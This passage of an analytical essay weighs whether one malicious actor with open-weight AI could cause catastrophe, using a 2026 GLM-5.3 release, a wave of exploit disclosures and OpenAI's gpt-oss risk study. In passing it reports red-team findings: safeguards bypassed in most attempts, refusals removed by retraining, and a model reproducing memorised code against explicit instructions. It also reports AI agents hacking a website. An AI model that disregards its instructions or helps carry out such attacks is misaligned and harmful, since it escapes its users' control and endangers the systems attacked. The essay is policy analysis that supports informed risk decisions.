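Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, give a hopeful precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until it breaks, have for years been better than people at finding flaws. Anyone, including criminals, could download them, yet they became a core tool of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites in the early years of internet worms.

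An organisation can also have access to defensive tools without being able to use them. Many hospitals, schools and small agencies run old systems and have nobody to repair them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes such organisations as facing stronger attackers but unable to make use of AI defences.

One gap is therefore enough to rob a hospital, but that falls far short of Bostrom's threshold. A catastrophic cyberattack would have to exploit a flaw shared by very many vital systems and do damage that people couldn't undo by restoring backups and replacing equipment. Halving the world economy for a decade would probably take lasting physical destruction. Premise 4 looks false for hacking alone, even at the level open-weight models reached in 2026.

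**Engineered pathogens.** Defenders are slower here, and the damage is permanent. They have to notice the outbreak, identify the agent, slow its spread, and then develop, make and distribute a treatment or vaccine. If infections double every five days, one case becomes a billion in 150 days. Noticing the outbreak on day 50, at about a thousand cases, would leave 100 days for everything else. This is a worst case, because real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but it shows why early detection is valuable.

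The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is not much evidence for such an important claim. An attacker must also get past the practical barriers that defeated Aum Shinrikyo. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen those barriers, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

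A single gap can matter a great deal at this stage, because an attacker can order from the one supplier that doesn't screen. After release, masks and ventilation don't have to stop every infection. If they bring the average number of people each case infects below one, the outbreak shrinks. This is the domain where one success could most plausibly be enough, but nobody has shown that a small team could make an agent as deadly and contagious as the one Bostrom stipulates.

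Persuading one person is a small success for a rogue AI, and a campaign to change millions of minds takes time and competes with other campaigns. Bengio cites a study from the Swiss university EPFL in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary people when it had information about the person it was addressing. He worries about a model trained further on millions of such conversations. Defenders can look for coordinated accounts, and Bengio proposes banning counterfeit human identities and requiring in-person registration for some internet accounts.

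Persuasion may be more dangerous as a step in another attack than on its own. An AI that talks one laboratory worker into handing over a pathogen sample doesn't have to convince the public of anything. The harm then depends on the pathogen, so this case belongs under the analysis of pathogens.

### Resilience instead of denying access

If the balance depends on surroundings, governments can try to change them. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts much of the single-actor argument, including that there will be attempts and that even one attack could kill thousands or millions, but she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to deny people access indefinitely.

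Her reason is that a *fixed* level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could watch only enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Rules aimed at the frontier don't have this problem, since the most advanced systems still need huge computing clusters.

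Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide spread. During that time, defenders could train the operators of power grids and water systems, build new security tools with the best models, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. Delaying a capability's wide release lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting the capability before it exists.

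The buffer has to last longer than the defensive work it is meant to allow. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by three to ten months, depending on the test. A software company can fix a browser in that time, but a country can't rebuild its hospital networks or develop a universal flu vaccine. Defenders would have to start such projects well before the frontier model appears, so much of Toner's plan depends on forecasting. She says the plan might fail if progress is very fast or several threats arrive together, and that it doesn't address AI takeover.

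Narayanan and Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and tell policymakers to reject nonproliferation. They argue that a model often lacks the information to identify a harmful request. A persuasive email may be marketing or a phishing attack (an attempt to trick someone into revealing a password), and only the sender knows which. They therefore want the main defences to be downstream, in email filters, browsers and the screening of orders for biological materials. They also fear that restrictions would take AI away from defenders while determined attackers trained their own. In a later essay they add that relying on one chokepoint is brittle, because a single breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat it.

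*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay, objects that superintelligent AI would change the world far more than ordinary technologies do. They partly anticipate this. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, but admit that spreading open models to increase resilience could unleash an out-of-control superintelligence if one is possible. They also admit that resilience needs cooperation among many agencies and organisations, which the US government has not been good at.

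Their historical examples have a deeper weakness. Software became safer because people survived the early worms and learned from them, but if premise 4 is true, the first failure would not be survivable. Only defences that exist before the first attack would help against a harm of that size. The history of cybersecurity is therefore good evidence about the kind of harm it covers, but very little evidence about bio-doom.

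That is a reason to build defences early, but not to choose between the two approaches. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do. Toner supports short delays for the same reason, and Kapoor and Narayanan grant that restricting access might help in the short run.

### A test for a particular capability

Four questions decide whether one success would be enough. They apply to one capability and one kind of harm at a time.

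1. If nobody responded, how much harm would one success do? Include any spread, and compare the total with a stated threshold, such as Bostrom's.
2. How long would defenders have between the first sign and the point where the harm is already catastrophic?
3. Could they stop it in that time with defences that exist now, including other AIs that they trust and have permission to use?
4. If they failed, could people repair the damage before it added up to a catastrophe?

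One success is enough only if the harm in question 1 reaches the threshold and the answers to questions 3 and 4 are both no. Three of the cases above come out like this:

| | Moderately easy nukes | Moderately easy bio-doom | Data theft through a browser flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one success | Part of a city | Billions of deaths | Stolen files |
| Time to respond | None after detonation | Perhaps weeks or months | Hours to weeks |
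| Can existing defences stop it? | Only before detonation | No, by assumption | Often |
| Can people repair the damage? | Partly, over years | No | Mostly |
| Is one success enough? | No | Yes | No |

For a real capability the answers will often be uncertain, so a probability is more useful than a yes or no. The expected number of catastrophes per year is the expected number of triggers per year multiplied by the chance that each would get past every defence and reach the threshold. If we expect one trigger every ten years and one in twenty would succeed, we should expect one catastrophe every 200 years.

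## Checking the argument against the release of GLM-5.3

The closest thing so far to a real test of the single-actor argument began in August 2026, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can build working cyberattacks largely on its own. Anthropic had withheld a model with similar skills from the public since April because it feared how attackers would use it. Several people had therefore already made public predictions about what would happen.

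### How the capability became public

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that the company withheld the model from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing, which gave chosen organisations access for defensive work. The aim was to find flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use).

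Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had let the model practise hacking in controlled environments, and considered it so capable that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners got access in the meantime. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

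Z.ai also used the launch to criticise Anthropic's approach. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, not only the users chosen by a few closed-model companies. Alongside the model, it released OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's own count of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Of these vulnerabilities, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old.

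### What the evaluations found

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests how well models find known flaws. This was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 scored, but SC Media notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, measures models' ability to develop exploits with a benchmark called ExploitBench. In its assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI counted the tasks on which a model reached each milestone toward a working exploit. On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

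In Anthropic's assessment, published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. They also found its safeguards weak. Simulated attackers got past them 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. It has less reason to exaggerate a rival's ability, and government testers also found that ability high. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

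The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole cyberattacks, using 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents. The model had to choose a way in, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once each. It moved between machines in the simulated networks and repaired its own scripts. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trailed the leading models.

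"At least once" is a generous standard. It suits an attacker who can easily try many targets and needs to succeed against only one, but it overstates the danger to a well-guarded target, because the first failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Irregular also found a problem with its test of bug-finding, in which it planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model got its answer partly from code it had reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't work for a real flaw, which is in the original too. Such tests may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3, or any other model trained on the same code, finds new flaws.

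In a separate test, Irregular explicitly told the model not to reproduce memorised code, but it repeatedly did. This matters for the careless route because someone who runs GLM-5.3 as an agent for an innocent purpose can't assume that it will follow its instructions.

### The Firefox study

On 29 October, Epoch AI published the most concrete demonstration, in which GLM-5.3 built attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a security fix can appear in the source code before users receive the update. During this "patch gap", anyone can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong, while nearly every user still runs the old version.

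Almost any criminal can afford a thousand dollars, so cost no longer does much to limit who can get such an exploit. But the attack works only during the gap, which Mozilla can shorten by shipping fixes sooner or delaying publication of the code that reveals them. Most other systems are harder to defend, because the gap stays open until each organisation installs the update. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

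### Who could run it

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the machine that runs it. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up about 750 gigabytes, and the model needs some additional memory to run. A top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes, but a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128, which is enough.

Servers like this cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but many companies rent them out by the hour. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would reduce the memory needed to about 375 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. A few very expensive desktop computers have that much memory, though they would run the model slowly.

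A teenager with a gaming computer therefore can't run GLM-5.3 privately, but a ransomware gang, a mid-sized company or any state can. A very large number of people have access to the model, counting those who use it through a hosting company, and premise 2 is probably true for small-scale hacking.

### What people expected

Many of the predictions were about Mythos Preview, and Lambert collected several of them in October. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that "it would be an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it warned that the fallout "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to gain new exploits for essentially all the software on Earth and said "it would be chaos".

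In April, Chmura more specifically forecast that attackers would make more use of known but unpatched flaws, raising the risk of large-scale disruption. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, was already worried about GLM-5.3's predecessor. He argued that no single task holds criminal hacking back, but that an AI run privately by criminals could help with many tasks at once, letting one person supervise a team of agents as they broke into a network and spread through it. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI president Greg Brockman published a warning about open-weight models with strong hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

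Lambert disagreed in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, written more than a month after the release of the weights. He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold Mythos Preview set and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview itself in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk. In his view, people who feared open weights had made a falsifiable prediction that the current models would cripple the internet's infrastructure, and that prediction was on course to fail.

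The statements by Lambert's opponents are harder to falsify than he suggests. "Could be severe" is compatible with almost any outcome, and none of the quoted warnings gives a date or an amount of damage. Lambert's own "fine" was just as vague, and he soon had to explain it.

### Black October

On 21 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the web. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had found the flaws. According to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), OpenAI called the discovery one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory. So the best-known event of the month began with a closed model controlled by a company that reported what it found. As further disclosures followed, people started to call the month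 "Black October".

Some attackers used the PHP flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* reports that Amazon's decoy computers recorded attempts to exploit them from 17 October, four days before the public announcement. Either somebody else had found the flaws or information about them had leaked while developers were repairing them. In one campaign, attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over 24 firewalls and a management server. Three of these systems belonged to an environment affiliated with the US government.

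Other flaws caused alarm with less reason. A VMware advisory was rated "critical", but its publisher knew of no attacks using any of the flaws in it. The US government did confirm attacks through Brotli, a widely used data-compression component. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance disclosed unauthorised withdrawals. Lambert treats these as poor evidence of a new kind of harm because the industry has a long history of thefts.

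The counts of flaws grew much faster than the counts of attacks. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, gives these figures:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's monthly vulnerability advisories before June 2026 | about 100 |
| The same in September | 975 |
| The same in October | 1,415 |
| Growth in all published vulnerabilities over a year | 105% |
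| Growth in vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used | 37% |
| September's Microsoft advisories that attackers are known to have used | 3 |

If the two growth rates cover the same period, the share of published flaws that attackers use has fallen by about a third. This supports Dontje's point that disclosing a flaw is not the same as turning it into a weapon. The damage may still have grown by more than 37%, because a single flaw can expose one company or a million. Attackers may also start using some of September's flaws later.

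The people who respond to attacks were under heavy strain. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that demand for one large firm's emergency team rose by double digits in six weeks, and that investigations that one consultant used to handle now took five to 20 people. Another team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work. Some defenders expected the pressure to last 12 to 18 months.

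Lake (2026), in *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, concluded that AI had given attackers an advantage. Lambert, by contrast, saw the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working. In his second post, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his earlier view, but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software.

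By the end of October, Chmura's forecast of more attacks looked right, and the disaster Wiblin feared had not occurred. Owners had shut down parts of the internet as a precaution. This did real harm, but it was far less serious than a shutdown by attackers would have been.

### Whether anyone could trace an attack to GLM-5.3

Lambert's observation that little had changed would be stronger evidence if people could tell which attacks involved GLM-5.3. They mostly can't, because the logs that help trace misuse of a closed model don't exist for a model running on a criminal's own server. A hosting company might have logs, but it would need to know what to look for and may be in a country that doesn't cooperate.

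With luck, investigators may still seize a machine, or find one unprotected, where the attacker left prompts, settings or an agent's notes. The finished attack code is much less useful for identifying what wrote it, because one model's code can look like another's or a person's.

As expected, then, some of the best-documented cases involve closed models. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes an attacker who used Anthropic's coding agent to get into the administration pages of 429 websites and steal records from four Ukrainian organisations. Ranking models by the number of attacks traced to them would overstate how dangerous closed models are relative to open ones.

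If investigators could identify the model in 5% of attacks that used GLM-5.3, there would be about an even chance that they had not identified it in any of the first 13. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that we could learn little about the real number of such attacks from a short or empty list of traced ones.

Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that the hackers who took over the firewalls had links to China. Even if this is right, it doesn't establish whether they used an AI model, or which one.

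Comparing the number of attacks before and after 28 August doesn't isolate the effect of GLM-5.3 either, because closed models were improving at the same time and OpenAI's discovery of the PHP flaws gave every attacker something new to try. After Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, a rise in attacks could also be due to a second strong open-weight model.

### Spread and willingness

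The release does support the claim that a dangerous capability spreads even if the first company to have it keeps it closed. GLM-5.3's weights were published 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It is less certain that GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. Counting back Barry's lag of six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. Lambert's claim that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold may therefore be overstated. If so, the quiet weeks after its release are weaker evidence of what Mythos Preview would have done.

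The autumn's attacks also show that many people will use a new hacking method within days. But the attackers wanted data, money or secret access to a network, all of which require a working internet. A ransomware gang that destroyed the banking system could not collect its ransoms. The attacks are therefore good evidence for premise 3 where the harm is theft or spying, but almost no evidence of how many people would end civilization if they could.

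### What the head start was worth

Glasswing's head start is a reason to doubt Lambert's claim about April. When GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months. A release in April would have given attackers the model before defenders had done any of that work, so we can't infer from a fairly calm September that April would have been calm too.

It is unclear how much the head start helped. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that the new models greatly increased the speed and volume of flaw discovery but did not make repairs faster. Dontje finds that large software companies can cope with the increase in reports for now, while many open-source projects are overwhelmed. The PHP flaws evidently remained throughout the head start.

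Finding 10,000 flaws helps most if attackers would have found the same ones. This is plausible where both sides use similar models, since both would find the easiest flaws first. The total number of flaws also matters. Dontje expects the numbers to level off and decline once defenders have worked through the backlog of old code. If so, every repair brings defenders closer to finishing. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, or new code adds them as quickly as people remove them, a head start of a few months achieves much less.

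The Firefox study adds a complication, because attackers can use a published fix to work out where the flaw is. Releasing many fixes at once can put people who are slow to install them at greater risk, even as it protects everyone else. A head start is therefore most useful if it leaves time to install the fixes as well as make them.

Z.ai's two-week delay was much shorter than the 90 days researchers have traditionally given a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish it. A partner who found a serious flaw on the first day of the delay could easily have still been waiting for a fix when Z.ai released the weights. The delay did give Z.ai time to test its own safeguards, although Baptista and Chen report that critics doubt these would hold once people download the model.

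### Why a calm autumn says little about worse capabilities

Premise 4, that one success is enough, already looked false for hacking before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The single-actor argument therefore didn't imply that the release would lead to a catastrophe, and the absence of one doesn't count against the argument. Some people had described a model of this kind as a weapon that could bring down society. If GLM-5.3 is as capable as the model they were describing, the absence of a catastrophe is evidence that they were wrong.

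Lambert is confident partly because he believes people are good at muddling through and fixing immediate problems. The PHP episode fits this belief well, since developers published repairs and website owners could restore their systems. People could not reverse the damage from a pathogen that had already spread in the same way, and a head start as short as Glasswing's would not give them enough time to prepare for one.

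The record is still too short to be reassuring, even about a catastrophe that GLM-5.3 could in theory cause. The model's weights had been public for about a hundred days by early December. Going that long without a catastrophe rules out, with 95% confidence, only an average rate above eleven a year.

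## Deciding whether to release a model's weights

No other single decision can raise N, the number of capable actors, as quickly as publishing a model's weights. That doesn't make every release reckless. Most models can't help much with a catastrophe, so premise 1 fails and N hardly matters. A developer who takes the single-actor argument seriously has to find out whether its own model is an exception, which it can do in steps:

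1. Measure what a determined actor could get out of the weights after modifying them.
2. Compare that with what people can already download.
3. Estimate how soon somebody else will release the same ability.
4. Estimate what defenders would gain.
5. Allow for the fact that nobody can undo the release.

OpenAI published a detailed attempt at the first two steps in August 2025, when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss.

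### What a determined actor could get out of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had often reported how frequently a model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this tests the released version, which a determined attacker will change. The team works at OpenAI, so it could retrain gpt-oss with the company's best methods before the weights were released.

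The hypothetical attacker had technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on an existing one. The first modification cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero and left its general ability about the same. The second was further training in biology and in hacking.

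In biology, OpenAI rates a model as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so it compared the modified gpt-oss with o3. The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. The modified model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had created training data to address that weakness.

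The hacking results were less worrying. After training on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, the model improved only slightly on professional-level ones, by an amount that could be due to chance, and it still scored below o3. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Training on hacking did little to fix these general weaknesses as an agent.

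An attacker can also try again after failing. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Somebody searching public code for flaws on their own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably alert its owner.

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have missed the true maximum. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try putting back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. The result also becomes less reliable over time because people keep inventing better training methods and software for running agents. An attacker in 2027 may get more out of the same gpt-oss weights than OpenAI could in 2025.

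### Marginal risk

The second step is to assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If ten equally capable models are already available, an eleventh gives a malicious person almost nothing new.

| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | About level on outside tests, mostly worse on OpenAI's own | Worse |
| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking (open-weight) | Usually level or slightly better | Not compared |

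On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss before it was modified. The modified version was generally the best of the open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues hadn't modified the others in the same way, so its real lead was probably smaller. They concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology without substantially advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

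The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than the one with other open-weight models. The team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. But OpenAI can still police how people use o3, which it can't do with gpt-oss. A closed model is a fair baseline only for abilities that attackers can reliably get out of it.

A worse problem with marginal risk is that small additions accumulate. Suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 1%, and each new release raises the number of capable actors by 10%. The first release adds a tenth of a percentage point. After ten releases there are 2.6 times as many capable actors (1.1^10) and the yearly risk is about 2.6%, even though each developer can truthfully report that its own release made little difference.

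Wallace and colleagues give the same warning, and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. Models released in the year after their study show why. No version of gpt-oss could get through a simulated network without hints, but by the following summer Kimi K3 sometimes could, and GLM-5.3 could build working exploits by itself. The timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), has only three releases between gpt-oss and GLM-5.3, including Kimi K3, which came out a month before GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 was a much smaller step from Kimi K3 than from gpt-oss. A developer can avoid this problem by comparing every release with the models available on one fixed date, or by setting a level of danger that no release may exceed, whatever else is available.

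The study ends by warning that even small open-weight models may reach OpenAI's "High" level if AI keeps improving at a similar pace. People can run such models at home, and many more developers can afford to train them. Wallace and colleagues expect that safe releases will then require new ways to stop people from retraining a model for certain tasks, and better defences against biological threats and cyberattacks.

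### Lower danger thresholds for open models

In November 2026, Z.ai and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which sets out rules for deciding when an open-weight model is too dangerous to release. It recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. This is partly because a developer can judge a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place, but has to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get it to do.

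If a closed model's safeguards stopped nine in ten attempts at misuse, for example, publishing the weights would let ten times as many succeed, even if no more people tried. More people probably will try once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer turn anyone away. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might try into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like a developer's. They point out that ordinary users needn't know how to remove safeguards, since a professional team can do it once and publish the result.

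The threshold also depends on how well society can withstand the harm, for instance through DNA screening or stronger cybersecurity. The same model might be acceptable in a well-prepared country and too dangerous in another. But a developer can't choose which countries download its model, so for harms that cross borders, such as pandemics, the least prepared country should count most in the decision.

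The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can release a green model with ordinary precautions, provided the risk stays acceptable even if someone maliciously retrains it. The developer suspends the release of a red model. Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. The developer of a yellow closed model can check users' identities and filter their requests, but publishing the weights would make both measures useless. Tse and colleagues instead recommend restricted or staged release, such as giving vetted researchers access first. They cite Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 as an example.

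They consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data to be one of the most durable safeguards, because further training can't reactivate something a model never learned. The gpt-oss study shows that removing only part of the material may not work. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets it used, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. The remaining half was probably enough for the model to learn the subject. Filtering also can't stop someone from giving the model the missing information later.

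A leading open-weight developer has accepted the principle of lower thresholds, which is encouraging because the developer has a commercial interest in rejecting it. But Tse and colleagues leave the size of the reduction to a "holistic judgment", so a developer eager to release a model can make it very small. They also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, which has the same weakness as assessing models by marginal risk. If frontier models become able to design a pandemic, a model well below them could still be extremely dangerous.

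Tse and colleagues also deliberately leave loss of control out of their framework, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The single-actor argument gives a reason to expect that it would, because more people would run powerful agents without supervision. Tse and colleagues also note that ordinary, well-meant retraining can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. These are reasons to look for evidence, but nobody has yet measured how publishing weights affects loss of control.

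### The case for publishing weights

Keeping weights closed leaves a few companies in control of a very powerful technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, considers preventing this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models and wants to treat the technology as a public good, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Her argument has the same structure as the single-actor argument. Even if only three organisations have an overwhelmingly powerful AI, one of them could use it to seize power, and nobody else would have anything comparable to resist with.

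Closed models also give governments a point of control. A government can order a company to block a dissident or hand over their conversations, but there is no company to order when the model runs on the dissident's own computer. Open weights therefore help activists resist authoritarianism. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* exaggerates this benefit by presenting open weights as the one thing that lets activists fight back, when they have other tools. The same lack of oversight also helps terrorists, so a developer can't keep the benefit and remove the harm.

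Many of the benefits are more ordinary. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model only three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal. The cassava model fits on a phone, and neither project needs an AI that can plan cyberattacks, so a rule that covered only the most dangerous models would not affect these projects.

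Researchers have a stronger case for access to the weights of large models. Some work on how a model reaches its answers requires the weights, and outsiders who have them can check a developer's claims about safety. Tse and colleagues also argue that testers can imitate attackers more realistically when they have the same access as attackers. A developer could give the weights privately to selected researchers, but it would then be choosing who checks its claims.

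Open weights also help defenders, and a closed model's safeguards sometimes hinder their work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Its staff used an open model to analyse the attack because their questions triggered closed models' security filters, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). An attacker with an open-weight model doesn't face those filters, so strict filters can leave the defender worse equipped. A closed developer could fix this by giving defenders a less restricted model, but it would have to verify them before the emergency.

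Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Amodei favours caution. Both have money at stake, since companies that run their own models need chips, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that a country leads in AI by spreading it through every sector, and that one frontier model isn't enough. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules against open weights would let other countries lead in open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority for the same reason.

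The last argument is that one developer's restraint is futile. *Beyond the Binary* points out that a company can decide a model is too dangerous to publish, only for another company to publish a similar one with minimal testing. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability at all, or only affects who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

Suppose ten developers could each release a model with the same dangerous capability, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so within a year. If one of them decides against it, there is still an 87% chance that at least one of the other nine goes ahead. That decision leaves a 13% chance of a year without a release, and perhaps delays the release in the other cases. But if all ten reduced their chance to 2%, the chance of any release would be only 18%. The argument that withholding weights is futile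 because others will release theirs is therefore a good objection to relying on one company's restraint, but a poor reason for every company to publish. It is also weaker at the frontier, where few companies publish weights and a rival may need months to catch up.

### Bengio's replies

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio wrote in 2024 that publishing weights was plausibly doing more good than harm to safety at that point, because it helped academic research and the models weren't yet powerful enough to be catastrophic. He objects to letting company executives decide when that stops being true, and thinks democratically chosen governments should decide instead.

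He compares the weights of a human-level AI to the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, which hardly anyone would want on the internet. He finds this painful as a scientist who values freely shared knowledge. The comparison supports restricting a model that is that dangerous, but we can't use it to determine which models are.

Bengio replies that open weights are a limited remedy for concentration of power. Retraining a model takes expertise, and if the cost of training the most advanced systems keeps rising, few organisations will be able to build them, whether or not they publish the results. He would rather force those organisations to include outside interests in their governance, disclose what their systems can do, and let trusted researchers examine the code without taking a copy. These measures would help if the danger is a reckless company, but would do little for an activist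 whose government sits on the supervising board.

In his FAQ, Bengio says that we only need to limit access to superhuman systems that are "not demonstrably safe", which is a narrower restriction than his critics sometimes attribute to him. Defenders could still use demonstrably safe systems, which answers, at least in principle, the worry that restrictions would disarm them.

For open weights, though, "demonstrably safe" has to mean safe even after someone modifies the model, and no developer can currently show that a powerful model meets that standard. Tse and colleagues report that existing safeguards typically fail against the range of changes a user could make. Until safeguards improve, Bengio's rule would in practice keep the weights of every superhuman system closed. Because the rule applies only to superhuman systems, it might also miss some dangerous models, such as the narrow, virus-designing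 AI in his Senate statement. A threshold for each dangerous capability, as in the Z.ai framework, fits his argument better.

### Chinese models in American companies

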